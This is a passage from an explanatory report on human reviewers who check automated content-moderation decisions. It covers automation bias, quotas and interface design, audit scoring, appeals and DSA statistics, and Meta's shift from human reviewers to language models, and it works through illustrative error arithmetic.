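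The survey attributes this partly to crowdworkers' wish to finish many tasks quickly, which gives them little reason to check advice. The same may be true of some outsourced reviewers. They know their platform's rules better than a crowdworker would, but if they have seconds for each post and a target to meet, they have just as much reason to hurry. Specialists on an escalation team are probably more like the experts in the survey. This fits the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which observes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

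The experiments were also short. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators labelled about 20 excerpts each, while a reviewer may work with the same classifier for months. Experience could teach reviewers where the classifier fails, but it could also make them complacent. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. A reviewer whose classifier is usually right will probably see its strengths first.

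Finally, Schroeder and colleagues compared their assisted annotators with people who had no hint of the machine's verdict. Most reviewers get at least one hint, because the post is in their queue. A platform that hid its classifier's verdicts might therefore see a smaller change in its reviewers' decisions than the experiment suggests.

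## How screens, time limits and quality scores shape decisions

Annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment spent about a minute on each excerpt, but many paid reviewers have far less time. According to the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025), reviewers in India routinely get about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, which leaves about 19 seconds for each if they never take a break.

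The figure comes from the study that Gupta and colleagues summarised. The full version, *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), draws on interviews with 16 reviewers in India about how they reach decisions. Chatterjee also watched reviewers as they shared their screens. Sixteen people cannot represent a worldwide industry, but watching reviewers work revealed habits they might not have thought to mention.

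### Seconds and quotas

Reviewers can recognise some violations almost at once, so a short average review time can be enough, depending on the mix of posts. Suppose 1,200 of a reviewer's 1,500 posts are easy and take 10 seconds each, while the other 300 are hard and take 55 seconds each. The reviewer can just finish in eight hours. If software then takes over half the easy posts and the employer fills the gap with more of what remains, the shift will contain 1,000 easy posts and 500 hard ones, and the reviewer will need more than ten hours. Unless the employer lowers the target, automating the easy posts leaves less time for each hard one.

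TikTok seems to be moving in this direction. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), a syndicated Bloomberg report, draws on interviews with 13 professional reviewers and replies from the companies. A TikTok representative said that reviewers now focus more on complex tasks that depend on context. Reviewers removed 60% fewer videos for shocking or graphic content as software handled more of these videos.

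Reviewers worked under time pressure before these tools existed. Sarah T. Roberts interviewed reviewers for *Behind the Screen* and found that they share similar conditions around the world, according to Jacobin's review of the book, *The Internet's Invisible Cleanup Crew* (2019). *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) summarises her account of a typical reviewer, who handles hundreds of items a day for low pay, decides each in seconds and has to memorise complex policies that often change. Such a reviewer has reason to use any shortcut, whether it comes from a classifier, a colleague or the number of users who complained.

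In 2018 Silver denied that Facebook's reviewers had to review a set number of posts. Michael Nkoko, who worked for one of Meta's contractors, told Bloomberg that he had a daily quota and that appeals against the software's mistaken removals added to his work. Both statements could be true if the contractor set the quota, or if the rules changed. *Who moderates my social media?* (Ahmad, 2023) describes Indian reviewers as part of a global industry in which clients' contracts direct the work, so a reviewer may face demands that are not in a platform's public rules.

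Employers can enforce such targets closely. GIZ's *Engineered precarities* (2026), a report by the German development agency and the Aapti Institute, describes software that records how fast and accurately people work, how long they sit idle and how they move the mouse. Workers with poor figures can be warned or lose their jobs. The researchers, who spoke to more than 35 experts, add that when software replaces a supervisor, workers lose a person they could negotiate with. One expert described a worker under strain who had been able to ask a supervisor for a lighter load.

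### What reaches the screen

In some workplaces, reviewers must finish one task before they can see the next. They cannot choose which posts to examine, though they are still free to judge each one for themselves. The order of the posts can influence that judgement. If software puts the most likely violations first, a reviewer may remove 40 posts in a row and start reading the next one expecting to remove it too.

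Reviewers in India had more control over their queues. Chatterjee saw them pick items they could assess quickly and leave complex ones in the queue. Under a quota, they used that control to avoid the posts that most needed human judgement. For the same reason, reviewers may not escalate difficult posts to a specialist if explaining a case takes longer than deciding it.

Employers also control how much context reviewers see. Joshua Sklar, a former Facebook reviewer, told The Markup, an American investigative technology news outlet, that he could see little except the post itself. If someone spelled out a racial slur across a series of images, he said, a reviewer looking at one image would have no way to tell. Gorwa, who has heard similar accounts, said reviewers usually can't see the full thread.

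Meta told The Markup that it gives reviewers additional information "when necessary", for example about words that can be a slur or a form of self-empowerment, but declined to say what Instagram's reviewers see. Gupta and colleagues found that queue software often separates a post from the conversation around it. Even a reviewer who knows the slang and follows the news may then have no more information about the post than the classifier received, and is more likely to make the same mistake.

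Some reviewers do not understand the language of the posts they review. Bereket Tsegay, who worked at TikTok's hub in Kenya, spoke Amharic but received videos in Kikuyu, Dinka and many other languages. If a video looked harmless and nobody had reported it, he usually left it up. If many people had reported it, he took it down. Chamisa (2026) retells his account from the *Christian Science Monitor* in *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20*.

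A person made these decisions without a classifier's verdict to copy, but anyone who could count the reports would have decided the same way. This is one man's experience, and Chamisa has an interest in the problem because he sells moderation technology. TikTok told Bloomberg that its software can match reviewers' workloads to their cultural knowledge, which would help people in Tsegay's position if it worked reliably.

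### Highlighted words and suggestions

Many moderation tools highlight words that may break a rule, so that the reviewer can check how the author used them. One reviewer in India was simply told to make sure that "none of the highlighted yellow words remained on the profile". Gupta and colleagues watched her remove the words without considering the context. If the software highlighted "addict" in a profile that said "recovering addict, five years clean", a reviewer following that instruction would delete the word, even though the sentence is about recovery.

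This is close to the rubber-stamping Wagner describes, though automation bias need not be the cause. The reviewer may have understood the sentence, but her supervisor had turned a prompt for human judgement into an order. Training her to be more sceptical of software would not have changed that order.

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which highlighting helped people moderate faster. They might have found the important phrase sooner or stopped reading the rest, and an experiment that measures only speed would not show which.

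Other reviewers ignore their tools. All but one of the 13 people Bloomberg interviewed said the AI tools they had to use made their jobs harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said of the suggestions, "We don't even look at them." She said they don't match about 80% of the time.

A reviewer using the pseudonym Kevin screens videos from sub-Saharan Africa for a TikTok contractor. He had used his AI tool for more than a year and estimated that it failed up to 70% of the time. In one video, it flagged a car's low fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which showed 200 kilometres an hour. It might also circle a young child's face and give the age as 17.

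The 70% and 80% figures are estimates from memory by people whose jobs the software threatens. A tool could also highlight the wrong part of a video and still be right that the video breaks a rule. But the interviews show that regular use doesn't always make reviewers complacent. Kevin's examples are the sort of implausible mistake that participants in Sekwenz and colleagues' study caught most often. A tool that made fewer and more plausible mistakes might influence him more.

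Ignoring the tool doesn't save Kevin time, because he has to correct its mistakes and enter very specific labels. He said this takes time away from more urgent problems. He also suspects that his corrections are training a system that will replace him, though his bosses haven't told him so.

### Clicks, menus and question chains

A reviewer may have an option that is too slow to use. On one platform in India, removing a post took two steps, while de-ranking it, which makes it less visible without removing it, took four. A reviewer there said, "Would never recommend de-ranking content as it would take time." If each step takes two seconds, de-ranking takes four seconds longer than removal, about a fifth of the average time for an item.

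The policy let reviewers keep, de-rank or remove an item, but the extra steps the screen required for de-ranking led to errors in both directions. The reviewer skipped items that the system had marked for de-ranking, so accounts impersonating other people often stayed fully visible until someone else acted. On some platforms, according to the University of Queensland, reviewers were more likely to remove problematic posts because removal was quicker. A platform that looked only at its records might conclude that its reviewers saw little need for de-ranking.

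A chain of questions limits reviewers more than a menu of violations does, because it splits the decision into parts. Kevin recalled a video of two people fighting, one of them with a weapon. He had to say whether the subject raised a hand, whether it came down at a particular speed and whether there was an impact. He was then asked about the other person's reaction, serious injury, and blood or mutilation, and he answered yes to all six questions.

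If software decides the outcome from these answers, the reviewer only supplies observations for a judgement made by whoever wrote the chain of questions. None of the six questions covers whether the person with the weapon was acting in self-defence or whether the video was evidence of a crime, so a reviewer might notice either and have nowhere to record it. Kevin thought the purpose was to teach the AI, partly because his colleagues often had to review the same video.

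Question chains have advantages too. When two reviewers disagree, staff can see which question divided them, and a reviewer can't remove a video just because they dislike the person in it. But a chain doesn't guarantee consistency. If two reviewers agree on each of six questions 95% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they will give the same six answers only about 74% of the time.

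### Being marked against the expected answer

Reviewers in India were supposed to be at least 95% accurate. An employer can measure this by having an auditor compare a sample of decisions with the labels the auditor considers correct. A decision that differs from the auditor's label counts as an error, even if the reviewer had a good reason for it.

Suppose an auditor checks 100 of a reviewer's decisions. Ninety of the posts are straightforward, and she makes careless mistakes on three of them. The other ten use local slang that she knows. She decides all ten correctly, but the auditor takes four of them literally and marks her wrong. She scores 93% and misses the target. If she had given the answers the auditor expected on those four posts, she would have scored 97% while making four more wrong decisions.

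Let *p* be the probability, in the reviewer's own judgement, that a post breaks the rule, and *q* the probability that the auditor's label says it does. If wrong removals and missed violations matter equally:

- To be right, she should remove the post when *p* is above ½.
- To score well, she should remove it when *q* is above ½.

A reviewer's own judgement of a post and their prediction of the auditor's label differ mainly when the reviewer knows something the auditor doesn't, and that knowledge is the reason for having a person review the post. The machine's verdict can widen this difference. If auditors see the same highlighted words or score as reviewers, the verdict may predict the auditor's label well even when it is a poor guide to the post itself. Deferring to the machine is then a sensible way to keep the job, and a reviewer might do it without trusting the machine.

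A reviewer who handles 1,500 items a shift could disagree with the expected label 75 times and still meet a 95% target. But ordinary mistakes use up part of that allowance. Even a reviewer whose decisions match the expected labels 96% of the time would, by chance, fall below 95% in about one in five audits of 100 decisions.

Gupta and colleagues found that reviewers adapt by making their own decisions more predictable. Over time they reduce a long rulebook to a list of "dos and don'ts" covering a few clear violations, which they can remember and apply quickly. Reviewers make this list themselves and may apply it without looking at the software's verdict, so using it is not deference to the software. But the list will handle a post that needs a subtle exception no better than a crude classifier would.

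Employers have a legitimate reason to score decisions, because without audits careless or prejudiced reviewers could go unnoticed and users would depend even more on who happened to open their post. The Instagram post that went back and forth through five reviews shows how much the choice of reviewer can matter. But the experts in Blackwell's research wanted moderation to be consistent and sensitive to context, and a score based on one expected label rewards only consistency.

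The expected labels are unreliable because people don't always give the same answer twice. Park and colleagues cite researchers who adjusted a standard toxicity test for annotators' inconsistency with their own answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier's score fell from 0.95 to 0.73. Scoring would improve if two auditors judged each post separately and the reviewer was scored only when they agreed. In the example above, the four disputed posts would not be scored if only one of the auditors knew the slang. This doubles the auditing work and does not catch mistakes that both auditors make.

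### What volunteers no longer see

In *Automated Platform Governance Through Visibility and Scale*, Wright (2022) examines AutoModerator, the Reddit bot that He and colleagues also studied. Wright objects to treating moderation as a series of separate decisions and judging software by its accuracy on each.

Suppose that, after a wave of spam, the volunteers who moderate a cooking community set AutoModerator to remove every post from accounts less than a day old. The bot applies the rule correctly, but this also removes sensible questions from newcomers. Volunteers who read only the remaining posts may start to think that newcomers have little to contribute. Even if they judge each of those posts carefully and independently, they won't see the evidence that the rule was a bad one.

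The volunteers can recover that evidence more easily than paid reviewers, because they wrote the instruction and can look through the bot's removals whenever they like. A reviewer working for a contractor usually has no authority to lower a threshold or look through the posts that software cleared.

### Softening what reviewers read

Some tools change the post itself. Park and colleagues designed HateBuffer to protect reviewers from the strain of reading abuse. It covers the name of the group under attack with a grey block and rewrites offensive phrases in milder words. The reviewer can click on either to see the original.

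They tested it on 80 people who acted as moderators for a fictional news site, judging comments drawn from a set of 100. One group saw the original text, a second saw comments with the targets hidden and a third saw milder paraphrases. The fourth had the complete tool, including the option to reveal the original. All four groups were between 75% and 80% accurate, but the third and fourth found a slightly larger share of the hateful comments.

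Surprisingly, people who read milder text found more hate speech. Park and colleagues suggest that such a tool adds useful friction by making people think for longer. Another possibility is that the paraphrases worked like highlighted words, since reviewers who can see which phrase the software softened also know which phrase it classed as offensive.

People who saw altered text rated the comments as less severe. On a platform where the severity rating determines the penalty, a user could get a lighter punishment because software had toned down the insult. The tool didn't reduce fatigue or negative emotions compared with the original text, but participants said in interviews that it gave them time to prepare for hateful content and helped keep them from getting used to the opinions they were reading.

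The results may not hold in a workplace with a quota. Whether a comment is hate speech often depends on whom it attacks, so a reviewer may have to click to reveal the target before deciding. Reviewers who avoided de-ranking because it took two extra steps might also skip that click and judge the paraphrase instead of the post.

### What changes would cost

The table compares five changes that might make reviewers more independent. The costs are illustrative and assume 1,500 posts a shift.

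| Change | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers decide before they see the verdict | At five extra seconds a post, about two hours a shift, or six minutes if it applies to one post in 20 | Douyin's volunteers already vote before they see other votes, but without a comparison group |
| Reviewers see arguments for and against, with no recommendation | More reading, about 30 seconds a post in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment | Participants resisted wrong advice much better, but made slightly less use of correct advice |
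| The queue includes unflagged posts | 150 fewer flagged posts a shift, if one in ten is unflagged | Apparently untested with paid reviewers |
| The menu includes "no category fits" | 15 notes a shift for staff to read, if reviewers use it for 1% of posts | Apparently untested with paid reviewers |
| Reviewers get twice as long | Twice as many reviewers | Indirect, from experiments in which people took their time and still followed suggestions |

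Asking reviewers to decide before they see the machine's verdict would also let the platform measure the verdict's influence. If a reviewer changes 12 of 75 answers after seeing it, an auditor can check how many of the changes were improvements. But a reviewer in a hurry could click anything first and wait for the verdict, so the platform would have to include the first answer in the quality score. Auditors would then also need to decide before seeing the verdict, because if it influenced them, reviewers would have a reason to guess it.

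Whether arguments are better than a recommendation depends on how often the machine is wrong. In Sekwenz and colleagues' figures, arguments lower accuracy by 4.7 percentage points when the machine's advice is right and raise it by 28 points when the advice is wrong. Arguments would therefore produce more correct decisions once the machine was wrong on more than about one post in seven. That error rate is realistic for a review queue, since software tends to handle the posts it is surest about by itself.

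Mixing unflagged posts into the queue would make it harder for reviewers to assume that every post is suspect, but it would uncover few violations. If one unflagged post in 1,000 breaks a rule, a reviewer who checks 150 of them a shift will find about one violation every seven shifts. Reviewers would also soon recognise harmless posts, such as holiday photos, as filler. Posts that scored just below the threshold for flagging would be harder to recognise as filler, and would probably include more violations that the classifier missed.

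A "no category fits" button would give reviewers some independence from the machine's categories, but only if it were quick to use and didn't lower their accuracy scores. It would also need a space for a reason, or it could become as vague as the "inflammatory" tag at *The New York Times*. If 1,000 reviewers each wrote even 15 notes a day, there would be 15,000 notes, so policy staff would have to read a sample and look for recurring complaints.

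More time would let reviewers open a thread or ask a colleague about a word, if the platform allowed it. It would do less to stop them deferring to wrong advice, since participants in Sekwenz and colleagues' study typically took more than three minutes and still often followed it. Ofcom notes that extra reviewers can be expensive, and that companies may expect diminishing returns as the additional staff deal with less harmful posts. Doubling the time for only the hardest tenth of posts would be cheaper, and would add about a tenth to total reviewing time if those posts now get the average 19 seconds.

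People who work on moderation policy and tools often know about these problems. In 2022 Blackwell held design workshops with 33 specialists from technology companies, universities and non-profit organisations, nine of whom had been moderators. Participants first described how moderation works now, then redesigned it without limits on money or technology. They said company leaders were reluctant to invest in safety and often put new products first.

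Blackwell argues that most technology workers lack the power to change this. The staff who design the system may therefore not gain all the discretion that reviewers lose, because budgets and growth targets limit them too. The workshops included few people in precarious jobs such as outsourced review, so they are better evidence of the designers' constraints than of the reviewers'.

Gupta and colleagues propose some cheaper changes. Platforms could give reviewers a rulebook that is quick to search, and make every kind of enforcement take the same number of steps. Removing two clicks from de-ranking would make that option usable again. They also suggest a separate queue for each type of violation, so that reviewers don't have to switch between rules. That could work against independent judgement, though, because a reviewer who opens a post in the hate speech queue already knows how the software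 classified it.

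## How often human review corrects machine errors

A platform might test whether changes like these improve review by counting how often its reviewers agree with the software. That count can be misleading because it also rises when reviewers copy the software's verdicts. Suppose software flags 1,000 posts for removal, and 800 of them break the rules. A reviewer who judges every post herself and is right 85% of the time will uphold 680 of the correct flags and 30 of the wrong ones, or 710 in all. An equally skilled colleague who copies the software's verdict on half the posts and judges the rest will uphold 855. The table also shows the results if the software improves and 990 of its 1,000 flags are correct.

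| Correct flags | Reviewer | Flags upheld | Wrongful removals left | Violations wrongly restored | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Judges every post | 710 | 30 | 120 | 150 |
| 800 | Copies half | 855 | 115 | 60 | 175 |
| 800 | Copies all | 1,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 990 | Judges every post | 843 | about 2 | about 148 | 150 |
| 990 | Copies half | about 922 | about 6 | about 74 | 80 |
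| 990 | Copies all | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The independent reviewer upholds 843 flags with the better software, nearly as many as her colleague upholds with the worse software. The two reviewers work differently, but these totals alone don't show it.

The table also shows that independent review can do harm. When 990 flags are correct, the independent reviewer catches eight or nine of the ten wrong ones but wrongly restores about 148 violations, so the platform would make fewer mistakes without her. If *π* is the share of flags that are correct, and *a* and *d* are again the reviewer's accuracy and the share of verdicts she copies, then review of *N* posts changes the number of mistakes as follows:

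mistakes avoided = *N*(1 − *d*)(*a* − *π*)

Human review improves accuracy only if reviewers are right more often than the machine's flags. The more often reviewers copy those flags, the less review changes accuracy, for better or worse.

The formula gives equal weight to a wrongful removal and a missed violation, which a platform or its users may not accept. In the first queue, the reviewer who copies half of the machine's verdicts restores 60 fewer posts that broke the rules than her colleague does, but 85 more users lose a post that broke no rule. The example also assumes that she is equally accurate on correct and incorrect flags. Real reviewers are probably less accurate on the incorrect ones, since people and software tend to make mistakes on the same posts.

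To measure how often reviewers correct machine errors, researchers need to know the machine's classification of each post, the reviewer's decision and the right answer. Public data rarely include all three.

### What the EU's records leave out

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to file a "statement of reasons" in a public database when they remove or restrict content, and to report how far they automated the decision. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, analysed 156 million statements that eight social media platforms filed in the database's first two months, September to November 2023.

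| How the platform described the decision | Share of decisions | Share of these where software found the post |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 60.7% | over 99% |
| Partly automated | 31.5% | 76.1% |
| Not automated | 7.7% | 71.8% |

Even among the decisions that platforms called "not automated", software first found the post in nearly three in four cases, and knowing this can influence the reviewer's verdict.

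These figures are out of date, and even in 2023 they mostly described TikTok, which filed 64% of the statements and had fully automated the vast majority of its decisions. Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest mostly reported partial automation, while YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn reported that people made most of their decisions. X described all its decisions as manual, but it filed only 0.2% of the statements.

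Platforms choose descriptions such as "partly automated" themselves, and outsiders can't check them because the database doesn't include the posts. That description could apply whether a reviewer spent ten minutes on a flagged video or pressed "confirm" after two seconds. It could also apply when a person judged one image and software removed its copies.

A more basic problem is that a platform files a statement only when it acts against a post. In the first queue above, the independent reviewer's decisions would produce 710 statements and her colleague's would produce 855, but the database would not include the flags they rejected. So even if every platform described its decisions accurately, nobody could use the database to work out how often reviewers override software.

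Drolsbach and Pröllochs found that the odds of full automation were about 77 times lower for illegal or harmful speech than for content outside the scope of the service, after allowing for differences between platforms and types of content. This fits the idea that people handle the rules that depend most on context.

Better software can also send more posts to human reviewers. The Oversight Board describes a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post that Instagram's nudity classifier removed. The rules allowed nudity for medical purposes, and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the post. Meta then improved the software's ability to recognise such posts. Over 30 days in early 2023, the improvements helped send reviewers 2,500 posts that software would previously have removed. Reviewers may still have removed some of them, but each post had a chance of a second judgement.

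### Who appeals

Appeals provide direct evidence of corrections, but only for decisions that users challenge. People are more likely to appeal if they think they will win, so appealed removals are not typical.

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them wrongly. Half the users whose posts were wrongly removed appeal, and so do 5% of the others. The platform receives 500 justified appeals and 450 unjustified ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse 53% of the appealed decisions, though only 10% of removals were wrong. If the platform made appealing so easy that everybody did it, the reversal rate would fall to 10%, with no change in the removals or the reviewer.

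The reversal rate can fall similarly when reviewers defer to the first decision. A reviewer who is right 85% of the time would reverse about 52% of the original 950 decisions, but if she copied the first decision on half of them, she would reverse only 26%. A platform could mistake the lower rate for evidence that its removals had become more accurate.

Users who lose an appeal can sometimes go further. In the EU they can take the dispute to a certified body outside the platform, and Meta's users can apply to the Oversight Board. Each stage selects cases again, so a high reversal rate at an outside body doesn't show that internal review is usually wrong. The 85% accurate reviewer would wrongly reject 75 of the justified appeals and correctly reject about 383 of the unjustified ones. If 10% of the wrongly rejected appeals and 1% of the correctly rejected ones went on to an outside body that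 never made mistakes, it would reverse about two-thirds of the decisions it reviewed, even though internal review was right 85% of the time.

The Oversight Board selects cases even more deliberately, because it looks for emblematic ones. Meta may also reverse its decision before the Board rules, as it did in the wampum belt case. The Board's decisions are therefore much better evidence of how mistakes happen than of how common they are. The 98% success rate for appeals over the Colombian police cartoon is similarly limited as evidence, because it concerned a single image.

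Platforms' own totals can also make it harder to tell how often appeals succeed. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers both appealed and restored content, but restored content includes mistakes that Meta found without an appeal. If 1,000 appeals led to 200 restorations, and Meta restored another 300 posts after discovering a bug, dividing restorations by appeals would give a reversal rate of 50% when the true rate was 20%.

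Whether an appeal corrects a mistake also depends on what the second reviewer learns. According to the Oversight Board, one in three users who gave a reason when appealing a hate speech removal in February 2024 chose "it was a joke". But in October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals system didn't let users explain their case or submit evidence. Both accounts can be right if users could pick a reason from a menu but couldn't add anything to it.

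Punto Informatico's *DSA* reports that Meta has since promised EU users a text box and up to three attachments, which it must introduce within four months. An artist could then attach an exhibition notice to explain a disputed picture. The second reviewer would have information that the software and the first reviewer lacked, so they would be less likely to repeat the mistake.

### Overrides that never took effect

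A correct reversal helps the user only if the platform's systems carry it out, and the chat platform Discord failed to carry out some of them. Discord matches uploads against known images of child sexual abuse, and an employee reviews the matches because similar-looking images can cause false alarms. During the review, the software should only pause the user's uploads.

From May 2026 a bug caused the software to ban the accounts instead. When staff reviewed and cleared the accounts, the same bug kept the bans in place. GMX quotes Discord's estimate that this affected about 8,200 accounts, plus another 200 over one weekend. The images that led to the bans included chessboards and item grids from the game Minecraft, according to Checkstep, a company that sells moderation software. Discord has since unbanned everyone affected.

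Discord's staff reviewed the machine's matches and rejected them, as defenders of human review would hope, but the users remained banned. An auditor checking the staff's decisions would have counted each one as a corrected error. A Checkstep post by a former Meta moderation worker says nobody noticed the fault for two months. Discord could have found it sooner by sampling cleared accounts each day and checking whether their owners could log in.

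Corrections can also arrive too late. The Oversight Board warns that automated systems work so fast that violations can accumulate and disable an account. If software wrongly removes several posts in an afternoon and suspends the user that evening, a reviewer who restores one post the next morning may not lift the suspension, because the platform also has to recalculate the penalty.

### Checking a sample of removals

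Platforms can avoid the selection effect in appeals by checking a random sample of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the company's worldwide precision for the first time, meaning the percentage of its removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram.

These percentages cover many posts. Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative site The Post Millennial, that Meta counted more than 36.5 million false positives on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than 570,000 a day in total.

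Meta's precision figures combine removals by software and by people, so they do not show who made the mistakes or how many more there would have been without review. They also leave out violations that stayed up. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* argues that a company will make fewer mistaken removals if it removes far less content. Precision could also rise if the company stopped removing doubtful cases.

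People also decide which of the sampled removals were correct. Meta acknowledges that these labellers sometimes make mistakes, and says it may have two people label a sample, with a third to break ties. Suppose the labels are right 95% of the time and the mistakes are random. If 94% of removals were correct, Meta would measure its precision as only about 90%, making its enforcement look worse than it is.

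When the software and the labellers make the same mistake, the measured error rate is too low. For example, if both take a reclaimed slur for abuse, removing the post counts as correct. A larger sample would not reveal the mistake, because the labellers would repeat it on the extra posts.

Labellers' standards can change, too. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the estimated prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, which affected how they labelled samples. By that account, the estimate rose by about half without users posting more nudity.

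Meta has also begun using AI to help measure prevalence. This could make the labels more consistent, but if the labelling model resembles the enforcement model, both may miss the same violations. Meta would then need people to check some of the samples without seeing either model's output.

### Meta's replacement of reviewers

In the spring of 2025, Meta wrote that it was beginning to see language models "operating beyond that of human performance for select policy areas", WYSU reported. By December, the company had described a test in which the models beat both its existing software and its reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonated celebrities. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors.

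In March, Meta announced that in early tests its new systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, while making over 60% fewer mistakes. It said the systems also stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. According to Meta, each change would have looked harmless on its own to a human reviewer. In cases like this, the software has more of the relevant context than the reviewer, although defenders of human review usually assume the opposite.

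Reports based on the Financial Times suggest that the change was already further along. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that Meta replaced roughly half of its human review requests with AI in 2025, before the March announcement. According to heise online, Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of 2026. The Financial Times's sources expected this to save billions of dollars. Meta disputed that cost was the reason and pointed to quality.

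Meta's main evidence comes from internal tests in which language models made 13% fewer errors than people on average and found 10% more violations. If reviewers were wrong about 150 posts in 1,000, the models would be wrong about roughly 130, an accuracy of 87% rather than 85%. At Meta's scale, that could still spare many users a wrongful removal.

Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that the accounts it consulted don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as an error or which languages it included. Nobody outside the company has verified the results. Meta may also have changed models since some of the tests. The Financial Times reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. A result for one model would not apply to the other without a new test.

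### Who set the correct answers

Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company compares a system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" before deploying it. If Meta used the same method for the 13% figure, it treated the experts' decisions as the correct answers, and it is claiming that its models match the experts more often than ordinary reviewers do.

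That is plausible, and working conditions may explain it as much as ability does. A contractor who has seconds for each post and can't see the conversation around it will often disagree with an expert who has time to look. Meta could test this by giving some ordinary reviewers the same time and information as the experts. If they then also made 13% fewer errors, the models' advantage would be their speed and cost.

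The experts' answers are a fair standard only if the experts decided on them before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise the experts could inflate the model's score, as annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment.

Experts also apply the company's rules, so tests that score a model against their decisions can't show whether the categories are right. When "tugeges" was on Meta's list of slurs, an expert following the list would have judged it correct to remove a harmless comment containing the word, and a model that made the same mistake would have scored well.

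Total errors can also fall while errors rise for some users. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 errors, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in a smaller one. A model that makes 720 errors in the first group and 150 in the second cuts the total by 13%, but speakers of the smaller language face 50% more errors. The Oversight Board had already warned companies against judging models by combined tests in which English is over-represented.

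The Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but urged Meta to publish its test results so that outsiders could see how the models perform across different cultures and conflict zones. They also called for independent oversight.

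Even a fair test of models against people wouldn't show how many of each other's errors they could catch. If a reviewer is wrong about 150 posts in 1,000, a model is wrong about 130 of the same posts, and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 20 posts and they will disagree on about 240. An expert who settled those disagreements with 90% accuracy would leave about 44 errors in total, compared with 130 for the model alone.

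If people and the model instead make 110 of the same errors, they will disagree on only 60 posts, and about 116 errors will remain after the expert helps. Having people read all 1,000 posts would then achieve very little. Meta's decision to replace reviewers is therefore easier to defend if people and models mostly make the same mistakes, but comparing their average error rates doesn't show whether they do.

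### What staff and outside monitors report

Some Meta employees dispute the company's account. They told the Financial Times that the models were still removing or hiding harmless posts. Heise online reports that they also told the newspaper Meta lacked sufficient measures of the models' performance. Meta rejected the criticism. If the employees are right about the measures, it would be hard to know how far to trust the 13% figure.

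Several Meta employees spoke anonymously to The Guardian in November 2026. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* relays one employee's account of moderation teams that had lost half or even two-thirds of their people. This employee had tried to raise problems with particular teams and found that the whole team no longer existed. Meta was cutting both low-paid contractors and full-time staff who handled complex cases.

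Employees also said that the AI misunderstood context, especially outside English, and that users now found it much harder to reach a person who could reverse a decision. Meta replied that users can still appeal, and it says people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Both sides could be right, because users may have a right to a human decision but wait a long time for one if few people remain to make it.

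These employees can see things that outsiders cannot, but they offer no error counts, and job cuts may have influenced their view. One of their complaints is that staff can struggle to work out why Meta's systems made a decision. According to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), the systems combine language models with older algorithms, and thousands of changing factors affect how they rank and classify posts. A reviewer might therefore restore a post without anyone finding the fault that removed it, and the same fault could remove other posts.

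Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries in the first half of 2026. According to Infobae, 514 of these involved Meta. There were 210 incidents on Meta's platforms in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was almost five times as high in 2026. Some news reports compared the 210 with all 657 incidents, including those that did not involve Meta.

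The rise doesn't prove that AI made more mistakes. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the 2025 figure covered removals and severe restrictions of accounts belonging to groups that work on gender, health and justice. The Centre also gives a figure of 81 for 2024. More groups may have learned where to report a problem, some removals may have been correct, and others may have had nothing to do with AI. Meta denied that censorship was increasing, and said most of the account removals that monitors had noticed in Brazil around the presidential election followed court orders or electoral rules.

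A few hundred incidents also can't show how often a company of Meta's size makes mistakes, since Meta itself estimates tens of millions a quarter. They are more useful for tracing what happens to people after a removal. Repro Uncensored knew of 296 cases in which someone had appealed, but it had a documented reply in only 98, and it's not known whether a person or a machine answered in those cases.

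## Who answers for a reviewed decision

Whether a person or a machine answered an appeal can affect the user's legal rights. In the European Union, people have extra protection when a company uses software alone to make an important decision about them. They can ask how the software works, have a person review the decision and contest it. If a person took a real part in the original decision, the company may not owe the user any of this. Wagner warned that companies could add a person to the process to avoid these duties, while giving that person little to decide.

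### When a click counts as a human decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects people from decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented.

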